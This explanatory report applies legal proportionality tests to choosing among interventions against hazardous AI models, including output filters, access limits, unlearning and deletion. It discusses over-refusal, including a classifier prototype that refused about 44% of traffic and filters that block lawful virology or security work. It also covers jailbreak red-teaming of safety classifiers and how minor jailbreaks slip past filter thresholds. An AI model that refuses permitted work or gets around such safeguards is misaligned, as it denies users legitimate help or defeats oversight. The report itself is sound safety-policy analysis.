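# Choosing the least restrictive effective intervention against a hazardous AI model

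## What makes a model hazardous and what can be done about it

A general-purpose AI model that helps millions of people write software, study biology and draft letters can also help a few of them break into computer networks or work toward a biological weapon. A hazardous capability is anything a model can do that could materially help someone cause severe harm. A developer or government that finds one has to choose among five responses: filtering the model's outputs, restricting who may use it, editing the capability out of the finished model, retraining it without the hazardous material, or withdrawing and deleting it. These differ greatly in how well they work and how much ordinary use they prevent. Under proportionality, a legal standard for such choices, the right response is the least restrictive one that is effective enough.

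### Weights, hosting and dual use

A model's weights are the learned numbers, often many billions, that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Users of a hosted model send requests to servers that the developer controls or authorises, without getting access to the weights. The developer can therefore see what people ask, tighten a safeguard after launch, and switch the model off.

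Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up most control over it on the day of release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of such models, a list that goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). More people have access, users can customise the model more deeply, they can adapt and run it on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate its use. Researchers value open weights for the first three properties, since much work on the safety and inner workings of models requires direct access to the weights. The last two make an open-weight model harder to defend. Attackers have more points of entry than they do with a hosted model, according to *Open Technical Problems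 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and researchers have studied the defences less.

Most hazardous capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system, and the question's wording doesn't show which of them is asking. The overlap is even more direct in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it.

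### Five places to intervene

Each of the five interventions acts at a different point between the training data and the user.

- An output filter acts on outputs: a separate classifier checks requests and responses, and blocks or reroutes those it scores as harmful.
- Access restriction acts on users: the developer offers the model, or its riskiest functions, only to people or organisations it has vetted.
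- Unlearning acts on the trained weights: the developer changes them so that the model loses a capability or a body of knowledge.
- Data filtering acts on the training data: the developer removes hazardous material and then trains a model on what remains.
- Withdrawal acts on the model's existence: the developer stops offering it and, in the most complete version, deletes the weights.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, separates measures that change the model from measures that change the system around it. Filters and access limits are part of the system, so they are easy to adjust, but they don't restrict someone who steals a copy of the weights. The paper therefore treats securing the weights as a protection in its own right. Unlearning and data filtering change what the model itself can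 do, so they affect every copy, although retraining a copy may weaken their effect.

Almost all of this appears in NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its table of example mitigations includes filtering training data, unlearning, misuse classifiers, limits on access and discontinuing a deployed model. The table does not include deleting the weights or rank the measures by how much they burden legitimate users. Treating the five as alternatives is a way to compare them, but no official body has adopted this scheme, and developers usually combine several.

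Developers of open-weight models have the most options before release, when they can still filter the training data, use unlearning to remove a capability or decide not to publish. After release, NIST warns, the options for rolling a model back are severely limited. A developer can take down its own download page and publish a safer version, but neither step changes the copies that other people already hold.

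### How evaluators establish a hazard

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help cause a catastrophe. The experiment would be dangerous and in many cases illegal, since international treaties restrict work on biological and chemical weapons. So evaluators use substitutes, ranging from cheap question sets to laboratory trials that last months.

The best-known question set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues built for more than $200,000 and described in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous material, but they stop short of the material itself so that publishing them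 does not help attackers. The first version held 4,157 questions. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can resist training, reports that the current public set has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives the split as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

Random guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores near that level probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would want. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them in the order a weapon would require. Yi-34B, a mid-sized open-weight model, already answered 76.3% of the biology questions correctly in 2024, which leaves little room to distinguish between today's much stronger models.

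To check whether WMDP's harmless questions track dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the biology portion, but it covers only two models, and there was no equivalent check for cybersecurity or chemistry. Even a low score needs careful interpretation, since a model can hold knowledge that it does not reveal in its answers. WMDP is therefore most useful for ruling out concern about a model. NIST would have developers use cheap automated tests in general this way, as a first screen, followed by more expensive and precise measurements if the result is worrying or unclear.

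The next step up is expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. A biosecurity expert, for example, may question the model as a malicious user would and grade its replies against a rubric. Shah and colleagues distinguish tests of the bare model, which show whether it has a dangerous capability and so needs protection, from attacks on the protected model, which show whether the protection is good enough. The results of both depend on how hard the testers try. A real attacker may have more time than a red team, so NIST suggests giving testers extra help, such as fuller access to the model or a task already broken into pieces. Expert testing can also overstate how much the model would help a beginner, because an expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer.

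Human trials called uplift studies address that last point. Researchers give some participants a model and the others only the usual tools, then compare how well the two groups do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of this type in a working laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet together with the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who judged the results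 did not know who had used a model.

The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although cell culture came close, at 68.8% with models against 55.3% without. The available models included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting virology protocols, but access to a model that did so well on a test evidently did not make beginners competent in the laboratory. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

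The models may still have helped. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a small hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate. The range is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but at the rates they saw, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

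The trial provides even weaker evidence about later models. It tested systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the final weeks, and developers have since released several stronger generations. Participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the model. More practised users, or those with software that links a model to laboratory tools, might do better. Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as an estimate of worst-case risk. The result remains useful as a baseline and as a reason to distrust arguments that predict a catastrophe directly from a test score.

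The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, however, describes an earlier uplift study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Because results have been mixed, developers have taken precautions against risks they could not rule out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 although its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, and OpenAI took the same precautionary approach with GPT-5-Thinking. In practice, a model is often called hazardous because nobody could demonstrate that it was safe, so an intervention often has to be chosen without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

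### Marginal risk, residual risk and the cost to legitimate users

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with search engines, textbooks and older models. Kapoor and colleagues and NIST both build their risk assessments on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that with existing tools the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people is 1 in 10,000 each year. The expected toll is then 10 deaths a year. If a new model raises the chance to 1.3 in 10,000, the expected toll rises to 13. The model's marginal risk is 3 deaths a year, which is the most an intervention on that model can prevent.

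Real estimates are far rougher than this. A result like the 1.42 in the Hong trial cannot be used directly in the calculation, because an attack is a chain of tasks and a model may help with only some of them. Even with a chatbot's help, an attacker can fail because of problems with materials, equipment or distribution. The baseline also changes as other models are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months. Once an open-weight model with the same capability is in circulation, the baseline in the example is already 13, and the marginal risk of the hosted model falls to nearly nothing even though the world is no safer. This is a weakness of the measure, because a long series of releases that each add little risk can together create a large risk that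 no single developer appears to have caused.

Interventions can be compared by their residual risk and their legitimate-use cost. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after an intervention. If a filter stops two thirds of the added harm in the example, the model's residual risk is 1 death a year. Legitimate-use cost is the lawful and beneficial use that the intervention prevents, degrades or delays. For example, a filter may block a student's harmless question, a doctor may get a worse answer from a model that has lost some of its biology knowledge, or a laboratory may wait weeks for access.

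Developers tend to state this loss of usefulness as an average over all use, which can be very misleading. Wybitul estimated from a million anonymised conversations on Claude.ai that about 0.85% concerned the biology of pathogens, and about 2.98% any kind of biology. A rule that blocked every pathogen question would therefore remove less than 1% of all conversations but more than a quarter of those about biology, and it might remove nearly everything a virologist uses the model for. If 200 of 100,000 users were virologists, and the rule took away 80% of their use and nothing from anyone else, the average loss per user would be only 0.16%.

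General test scores hide losses in specific subjects. In one unlearning experiment by Li and colleagues, the overall score barely moved while the scores on virology and computer security fell sharply. The professions that lose most are often the ones that protect everyone else. A security engineer who cannot get help finding a flaw leaves it open for longer, and a vaccine researcher who cannot get an answer works more slowly, so the loss of legitimate uses can itself add risk.

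## The four-step proportionality test

Estimates of residual risk and legitimate-use cost do not settle which intervention to choose, because someone still has to decide how much lost use a given reduction in risk is worth. Courts face the same problem whenever a government restricts people's freedom for the sake of a public good, and in much of the world they handle it with a proportionality test. A court takes the measure through four steps and rejects it if it fails any of them:

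1. Legitimate aim: the government must be pursuing a purpose important enough to justify a restriction.
2. Suitability: the measure must help to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no less restrictive measure would achieve it equally well.
4. Balancing: the benefit must justify the burden.

### Origins and national versions

Prussian administrative courts developed the test in the late nineteenth century to limit the discretion that statutes gave the police. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later brought it into constitutional law and applied it to statutes that restrict fundamental rights. According to Stone Sweet and Mathews's *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, it then spread across Europe, to Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel, and into the law of the European Union, the European Convention on Human Rights and the World Trade Organization.

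Canada's version of the test comes from a drug case. In 1981, according to the Canadian legal magazine LawNow, police found eight one-gram vials of hashish oil on David Oakes outside a tavern in London, Ontario. Section 8 of the Narcotic Control Act required anyone possessing a narcotic to prove that they did not mean to sell it. The Supreme Court of Canada struck the section down in *R v Oakes* (1986). It held that possessing a tiny quantity does not imply an intent to traffic, so the law failed the suitability step, which Canadian courts call rational connection. Judges have since applied the Oakes test in more than 1,700 written decisions.

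Few laws fail the rational connection step, because the government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose a measure may help, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law. The guide also names only one case, R v K.R.J. (2016), in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed every earlier step but failed the final balancing. Much of the dispute in Canada is therefore over necessity, or "minimal impairment".

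In EU law, courts usually apply the test more strictly to member states than to the EU itself. They normally hold member states to the least restrictive means, but usually overturn an EU act only if it is manifestly disproportionate (*Proportionality in EU Law*, 2017). *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent statement of the EU test for AI. Several of its authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Under this version, a measure is suitable if it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness for a legitimate aim, necessary if no less restrictive means is equally effective, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Regulators have some discretion where the assessment is complex and a court could not do it better in hindsight.

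Mougan and colleagues apply the test to evaluations, to decide how much testing a regulator may demand from a developer. The benefit of an evaluation is the information it provides about a risk, and the burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion into the developer's business. Their case study compares three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, so a failure is informative but a success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench better matches the conditions in which security experts work, but it requires setting up several systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and use the others only if its results were worrying. The paper does not apply the test to filters,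 unlearning or deletion.

The closest American counterpart is strict scrutiny. A US law that restricts a fundamental right must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it, which means restricting little beyond what the interest requires. In many free-speech cases, the government must also show that it chose the least restrictive means. But strict scrutiny has no separate balancing step. *All Things in Proportion* (Mathews and Stone Sweet, 2011) describes the US Supreme Court as deeply divided over whether, when and how judges should balance rights.

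These doctrines bind governments. A company does not have to satisfy a constitutional court when it filters or withdraws its own model, but it can use the test voluntarily to organise its decision and explain it to others.

### The test as a procedure

The four steps come from law. The symbols and risk threshold below were devised to compare AI interventions, and no court or regulator has adopted them.

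- R₀ is the expected harm with no intervention.
- Rᵢ is the residual risk under option i.
- Uᵢ is a cautious upper estimate of Rᵢ, for instance a figure that the analyst gives Rᵢ only a 5% chance of exceeding.
- Lᵢ is the legitimate-use cost of option i.
- T is the tolerable-risk threshold, the largest residual risk that the decision-maker will accept.

The legitimate aim is to bring the risk down to T. If even a cautious estimate of R₀ is below T, no intervention is justified. Otherwise, option i is suitable if Rᵢ is below R₀, and effective if Uᵢ is at most T. The necessity step is to choose the effective option with the smallest Lᵢ. The balancing step is to judge whether the harm prevented, R₀ − Rᵢ, justifies Lᵢ.

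In the earlier example, a hosted model adds 3 expected deaths a year, so R₀ = 3. This case also assumes that T is 1.5 and that no copy of the weights has leaked. The developer has three options, and the burden of each is measured in hours of lawful work that users lose each year. All the figures are invented.

| Option | Residual risk (Rᵢ) | Upper estimate (Uᵢ) | Legitimate-use cost (Lᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
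| Output filter | 1.0 | 2.0 | 20,000 hours |
| Restricted access | 0.2 | 0.4 | 200,000 hours |
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 40,000,000 hours |

All three options reduce the risk, so all are suitable. With the filter, the best estimate of the remaining risk is below the threshold, but the upper estimate is above it, so the filter doesn't count as effective. Restricted access and deletion both count as effective, but restricted access imposes a much smaller burden, so only it passes the necessity step.

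The balancing step weighs the 2.8 expected deaths a year that restricted access prevents against the 200,000 hours of work that users lose, or about 71,000 hours for each death. A working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours. Most people would probably accept losing slightly less than one career's worth of work to save a life, especially if the loss is spread over many users. Deleting the model instead would prevent another 0.2 deaths, but users would lose another 39.8 million hours, which is 199 million hours per death, or nearly 2,500 careers.

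If the selected option fails at the balancing step, the other effective options will usually fail too, because they all impose greater burdens. The decision-maker then has to either tolerate a higher risk or find a better option.

### "Equally effective" or "effective enough"

A court using the classic wording would reach a different result in this example. It could reject deletion as unnecessary only if a milder option were equally effective. No milder option in the table brings the risk to zero, so deletion would pass the necessity step even though it prevents 200 times as much lawful work as restricted access does.

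Mougan and colleagues plot evaluations on a graph by burden and effectiveness. They count an evaluation as necessary if it lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no alternative is at least as effective with less burden. All three of their cyber tests lie on the frontier, and so would all three interventions in the table. A strict necessity step can therefore remove only wasteful options, such as a second filter that blocks more harmless requests than the first but stops no more attacks. Deletion is at the frontier's most burdensome and most effective end, where almost no alternative is as effective. Mougan and colleagues list deciding which evaluations count as equally effective as an open research problem. They accept that when the evidence can't settle this, someone has to judge whether the remaining difference matters.

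Lawyers have long disagreed about how to read the necessity step. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, argues that a strict reading can make it either too hard or too easy for a government to pass. It is too hard if judges search diligently for alternatives. US Supreme Court Justice Harry Blackmun remarked in 1979 that a judge would be "unimaginative indeed" not to think of something slightly less restrictive. Robert Alexy, a German theorist whose account of rights supports the strict reading, considered compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets obviously justified. But a major advertising campaign, partly funded by manufacturers, might protect health better without requiring changes to their packets. Bilchitz notes that, on a strict reading, the warnings could fail the test for that reason alone.

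The test becomes too easy to pass if judges take "equally" literally. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, holds that the alternative must achieve the purpose with the same intensity and efficiency, and differ only by restricting the right less. An alternative that costs the state more therefore does not count. Hardly any alternative meets this standard, and Barak accepts that most of the scrutiny then happens at the balancing step.

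German judges have applied the test less literally. The Federal Constitutional Court once reviewed a ban on sweets that consumers might mistake for chocolate but that were mainly puffed rice with cocoa powder. It found the ban unnecessary because a label would protect consumers equally well. Bilchitz points out that a label can't protect them exactly as well, since some shoppers don't read labels and a ban would prevent every mistake. Alexy defended the ruling by calling the two measures "broadly" equal. Whether a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests is broadly equal to deleting the model depends on how much harm the other 5% could cause.

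The Supreme Court of Canada openly relaxed the wording in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Alberta had put photographs on driving licences since 1974 but exempted people who objected on religious grounds, and about 450 people held licences without a photograph. In 2003 the province ended the exemption so that it could check every licence holder's face against a database and reduce identity theft. The Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony, a rural religious community whose members believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed willingly, challenged the rule. The majority wrote that an alternative need not satisfy the government's objective to exactly the same degree as the challenged rule, as long as it achieves the objective "in a real and substantial manner".

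The Hutterites still lost, by four votes to three. The majority decided that licences without photographs would significantly compromise the province's aim. Justice Rosalie Abella, dissenting, replied that the exemption had existed for 29 years without evidence of harm, and that more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so were missing from the database anyway. Justice Louis LeBel, also dissenting, thought the court should also ask how far the province should attain its goal, and observed that absolute safety is probably impossible in a democratic society. The judges still disagreed under the relaxed standard, but their disagreement was now openly about how much protection is enough.

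Bilchitz builds a "moderate" necessity test on the Canadian wording. A court identifies the feasible alternatives, keeps those that achieve the objective in a real and substantial manner, and estimates how much each would restrict rights. It then compares the remaining options on effectiveness and restriction of rights, and decides whether the government's measure is the best of them. This brings some balancing into the necessity step. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, objects that courts deceive themselves if they make value judgments at a stage that looks neutral, and that mixing the steps makes results less predictable. Bilchitz answers that value judgments are unavoidable at that stage, and that a limited comparison between alternatives differs from asking whether the aim is worth the sacrifice. Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025) write in *Clarifying the Necessity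 Requirement in Proportionality Testing* that legal philosophers have not settled the matter, and they ask whether necessity requires the least intrusive means or only a less intrusive one.

The threshold T is a numerical version of "effective enough". It meets part of Grimm's objection, because it states the value judgment as a number instead of leaving it implicit in the word "enough". However, a hard threshold is cruder than Bilchitz's comparison. Suppose a fourth option imposed a burden of 201,000 hours and left a residual risk of 0.05. The threshold rule would still select restricted access, with a burden of 200,000 hours and a risk of 0.2, because both options meet the threshold and restricted access is slightly less burdensome. Bilchitz's method would allow the better choice, the fourth option. A decision-maker using T should therefore also consider options slightly more burdensome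 than the one the rule selects.

### Setting the threshold

In the example, the choice of T determines the intervention. If T is 2 or more, the filter is enough. If T is at least 0.4 but less than 2, the procedure selects restricted access, and below 0.4 only deletion is left. Better measurements can narrow the gap between Rᵢ and Uᵢ, but they can't determine how many expected deaths a society should tolerate. Mougan and colleagues similarly conclude that, in evaluations, choosing a point on the frontier ultimately takes a normative judgment.

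A developer earns money from the use of its model and would bear only a small part of the harm from an attack, so it has a reason to set T too high. A security agency has a reason to set it too low, since the public would blame it for an attack but probably not for a vaccine that arrived a year late. The Canadian majority in the Hutterian case placed the main responsibility for hard policy choices with the elected legislature and the bodies it appoints. The same reasoning supports having a legislature or regulator set T in public, with developers free to adopt a stricter figure for themselves.

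The decision-maker should also set the threshold, T, before anyone scores the options. Bilchitz warns that a vague standard lets courts read "equally effective" strictly when they want to save a measure and loosely when they want to strike it down, and a decision-maker who sets T last can do the same. A decision-maker can also rig the result by defining the aim too narrowly. Barak observed that the more narrowly a court defines a law's purpose, the harder it becomes to find a milder way to achieve it. If the aim is to ensure that nobody ever gets dangerous help from a particular model, T is zero and only deletion can meet it. Canadian courts try to prevent this by rejecting objectives that merely describe the means the legislature chose. An aim such as "reduce the added risk of a mass-casualty attack to a tolerable level" allows the decision-maker to compare deletion with milder options.

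Two other choices can change the result as much as the value of T. The first is the confidence level used for Uᵢ. An analyst who requires 99% confidence instead of 95% will reject more of the milder options at the same T. The second is whether T applies to each model or to all models combined. If ten models each add 1.5 expected deaths a year, every developer meets the threshold in the example, but the total is 15. A limit on each model therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total.

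Sometimes no option meets T. An open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded may stay above the threshold whatever its developer does. The decision-maker then compares the suitable options by how much harm each prevents and the burden it imposes. Failing to meet T does not by itself justify the harshest measure, since withdrawing the official copy may prevent very little harm once other copies are in circulation.

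### Proof, uncertainty and irreversibility

Under the Oakes test, the government has to justify a restriction on the balance of probabilities, and it should produce evidence of why it did not choose a less intrusive measure. The Department of Justice Canada notes that reason and logic may be enough where scientific evidence is inconclusive or impossible to obtain. Some judges in Israel have instead placed the burden on the challenger. In a 1994 case, Justice Goldberg held that the challenger must point to a specific, clear alternative that would fulfil the law's purpose and restrict the right significantly less. Bilchitz objects that such a presumption lets a court avoid the inquiry altogether, and would instead give more weight to each side's evidence on the matters that side is best placed to know.

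That division suits AI well, because no single party holds all the facts. A government that orders a withdrawal should have to show that R₀ exceeds T and explain why milder options would fail. The developer has the logs and test results, so it should supply the evidence for Uᵢ, and a regulator can reasonably assume a high figure if it doesn't. Users are the best source on Lᵢ, especially those in small professions, whose losses barely affect an average.

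Uncertainty can support either a harsher or a milder response, depending on where it enters the assessment. In the procedure above, it raises Uᵢ, which counts against the milder options. This effect could be large. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the pooled estimate of the boost to novices' success rate was 42%, but its upper limit was 162%, almost four times as high. If R₀ in the example were equally uncertain, the upper estimate for restricted access would rise from 0.4 to about 1.54, just over the threshold, and deletion would become the only effective option. This calculation exaggerates the risk because it multiplies one cautious figure by another, but it shows how uncertainty about the hazard can lead to deletion without new evidence that the safeguard is weak.

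Alexy's "second law of balancing" pulls the other way: the more a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual premises must be. Alexy built this into a weight formula, which *How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones* sets out. With E for the reliability of the evidence, it reads:

Weight of aim 1 against aim 2 = (I₁ × W₁ × E₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × E₂)

Alexy's formula weighs one aim against another. For each aim, it multiplies how seriously the decision would affect it, its importance in the abstract and the strength of the evidence, then divides the first aim's product by the second's. Effects score 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious), and evidence scores 1, ½ or ¼. Suppose that safety and lawful use matter equally in the abstract, so their importance cancels out. Weak evidence (¼) suggests that a model could cause serious harm (4), while withdrawing it would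 certainly (1) cause a moderate loss of use (2). The weight of safety relative to lawful use is then (4 × ¼) / (2 × 1) = ½. Because that is less than 1, withdrawal is not justified. If further testing made the evidence solid (1), the weight would rise to 2 and withdrawal would be justified.

A cautious Uᵢ and Alexy's second law can therefore lead to opposite responses to the same weak evidence. The conflict is easiest to resolve by getting better evidence before doing anything permanent. Mougan and colleagues take this approach to precaution, a binding principle of EU administrative law, and argue that evaluators should use progressively more demanding tests until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. A temporary restriction can limit the danger in the meantime.

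This gives reversible measures an advantage that the basic procedure leaves out. In the example, suspending the hosted model for a month would lose about 3.3 million hours of work, while deleting it would lose 40 million for every year it is gone. As long as the weights remain secure, a suspended model is no more dangerous than a deleted one. The milder measure is therefore equally effective, which is unusual, and deletion fails even the strict necessity step unless there is a real danger that someone will steal the weights or put the model back into service too early. Permanent deletion also raises separate legal questions, which the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend's test for court-ordered deletion and Article 93 of the EU AI Act address differently.

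Harm can be irreversible too. Nobody can bring back people killed in an attack or recall model weights that others have downloaded. Waiting for evidence is reasonable only if the interim measure keeps the risk low while the tests run. A developer still deciding whether to publish a model's weights has more reason to wait than one running a hosted model it can switch off.

### Whether safety and use can share a scale

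Some critics reject the balancing step altogether. They are a minority, since Mathews (2021), in *Rights in the Balance*, describes proportionality as the dominant approach to human rights claims worldwide and notes that most recent books broadly approve of it. The Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis was among the most prominent critics. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*, Tsakyrakis called the test a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. *Human Rights in Times of Illiberal Democracies* summarises part of the argument as being that the weighing has no common metric, so a subjective judgment passes for a measurement. The article also objected on moral grounds. Tsakyrakis later summarised this objection in *Total Freedom*, writing that a just society can't let the protection of rights depend on circumstances, the will of the majority or how rights balance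 against other goods.

Francisco Urbina develops the criticism at book length in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017). Urbina argues that if balancing means finding the option with the most total value, it fails because the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning no single unit measures them all. If it means open-ended moral reasoning, it gives judges too little legal guidance. Urbina would replace the test with rights that are absolute but more narrowly defined. A reviewer in *The Rule of Law Sold Short* doubts that this avoids the problem, because the alternative seems to depend on proportionality and balancing as much as the test does.

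Alexy replies that judges compare how seriously a decision would affect health and commerce, rather than comparing the two directly, and that people can often agree on seriousness without a common unit. For example, a printed warning is a minor burden on a tobacco company, while smoking is a serious danger to health. Barak proposes comparing changes at the margin, using their importance to society as the common measure. The Israeli Supreme Court, over which Barak then presided, made this kind of comparison in a 2004 case. The army had chosen a route for a separation barrier that cut Palestinian villagers off from their land, and the villagers proposed other routes that the army considered less secure. The court compared a small loss of security with a large reduction in hardship, without trying to value security or farmland as a whole, and found the army's route disproportionate.

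These replies work well for lopsided cases but poorly for close ones. In the example, the choice between deletion and restricted access is lopsided, since almost nobody would give up 2,500 careers of useful work to prevent one expected death. If the figure were three careers, reasonable people would disagree, and neither Alexy's three grades nor Barak's margins would settle the disagreement.

The procedure limits the problem of comparing lives with lost work by postponing the comparison. Suitability and effectiveness require only a scale of harm, and necessity requires only a ranking of options by how much legitimate use they prevent. The comparison takes place in the balancing step and, less visibly, in the choice of T, because anyone who sets T above zero accepts some risk to preserve use. Even the ranking by lost use can involve a value judgment, because the table counts an hour lost by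 a virologist the same as an hour lost by a student, though the two may not be equally important.

Tsakyrakis's moral objection has less force here than in a human rights court, because access to a particular company's chatbot is not usually a fundamental right. It has more force when a government forbids a researcher to publish, or when one group of users bears nearly all of the burden. For cases like these, the legal scholar Jochen von Bernstorff proposes replacing the final balancing with fixed rules that people can know in advance for each type of case. A regulator might rule, for example, that no safeguard may block emergency medical advice, even if the resulting increase in Lᵢ looked small. Bilchitz is sympathetic but doubts that anyone could write such rules without doing some balancing first.

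## Output filters

An output filter is usually the first intervention to consider under the four-step test, because it leaves the model available to everyone and most users never set it off. In the invented example, the filter failed only because its residual risk was too uncertain. Real filters have a similar problem. A developer can count the requests its filter blocks but not the harmful ones it misses, so there is much firmer evidence of how much a filter restricts users than of how well it protects against harm. Most of the public figures come from developers, especially Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

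### From written rules to a blocked request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first filter in its current line. The developer starts by writing a "constitution", a plain-language list of subjects to block and subjects to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked subjects include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed subjects include common medicines, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The list of allowed subjects proved essential for limiting needless refusals.

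A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for every category. Software translates and rephrases them and adds known types of attack, so that the same content appears in many forms. The developer also mixes in ordinary harmless conversations. If a new danger emerges, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples the same way.

These examples train the classifier, a language model that is often smaller than the model it guards. In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer as the model wrote it. The second classifier updated its score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system could stop an answer partway through.

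When the score passes a threshold, the system either refuses the request or reroutes it to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it arranged for Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, to answer the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged, and for users to be told when this happened. A rerouted user loses only the difference in quality between the two models, and someone seeking dangerous help gets no more than the weaker model can give.

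### The threshold and the safety margin

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the false positive rate on ordinary multi-turn conversations could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. They fixed the burden first and accepted whatever risk was left, which reverses the order of the proportionality procedure.

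Decision theory offers a simple rule for setting the threshold. Suppose that blocking a harmless request causes a loss of C, answering a harmful one causes a loss of H, and the classifier's score is an accurate probability p that the request is harmful. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C from blocking and p × H from answering, so the developer should block whenever p is greater than C / (C + H). If answering a harmful request is 9,999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and nearly every request that scores just above it is harmless.

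If rerouting a harmless request does a tenth as much harm as blocking it, the best threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, so a gentler response justifies flagging more requests. Real scores are less reliable as probabilities than the rule assumes, and nobody knows H precisely, but the rule shows why a careful developer may knowingly block many harmless requests.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls them a "safety margin". According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a request that gets only slightly past the filter's boundary is likely to be one the developer blocked out of caution.

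In cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifier to separate four kinds of request. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals do such work every day. It aims to allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk dual use falls between these and includes finding flaws that other widely available tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, and the blocked requests make up much of the safety margin.

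The categories affect what a false-positive rate means. If a developer counts only unintended blocks, the rate omits a penetration tester whose lawful work is blocked as high-risk dual use. That tester's loss is still part of the filter's burden on legitimate users.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known results from January 2025 come from two systems. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public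 product.

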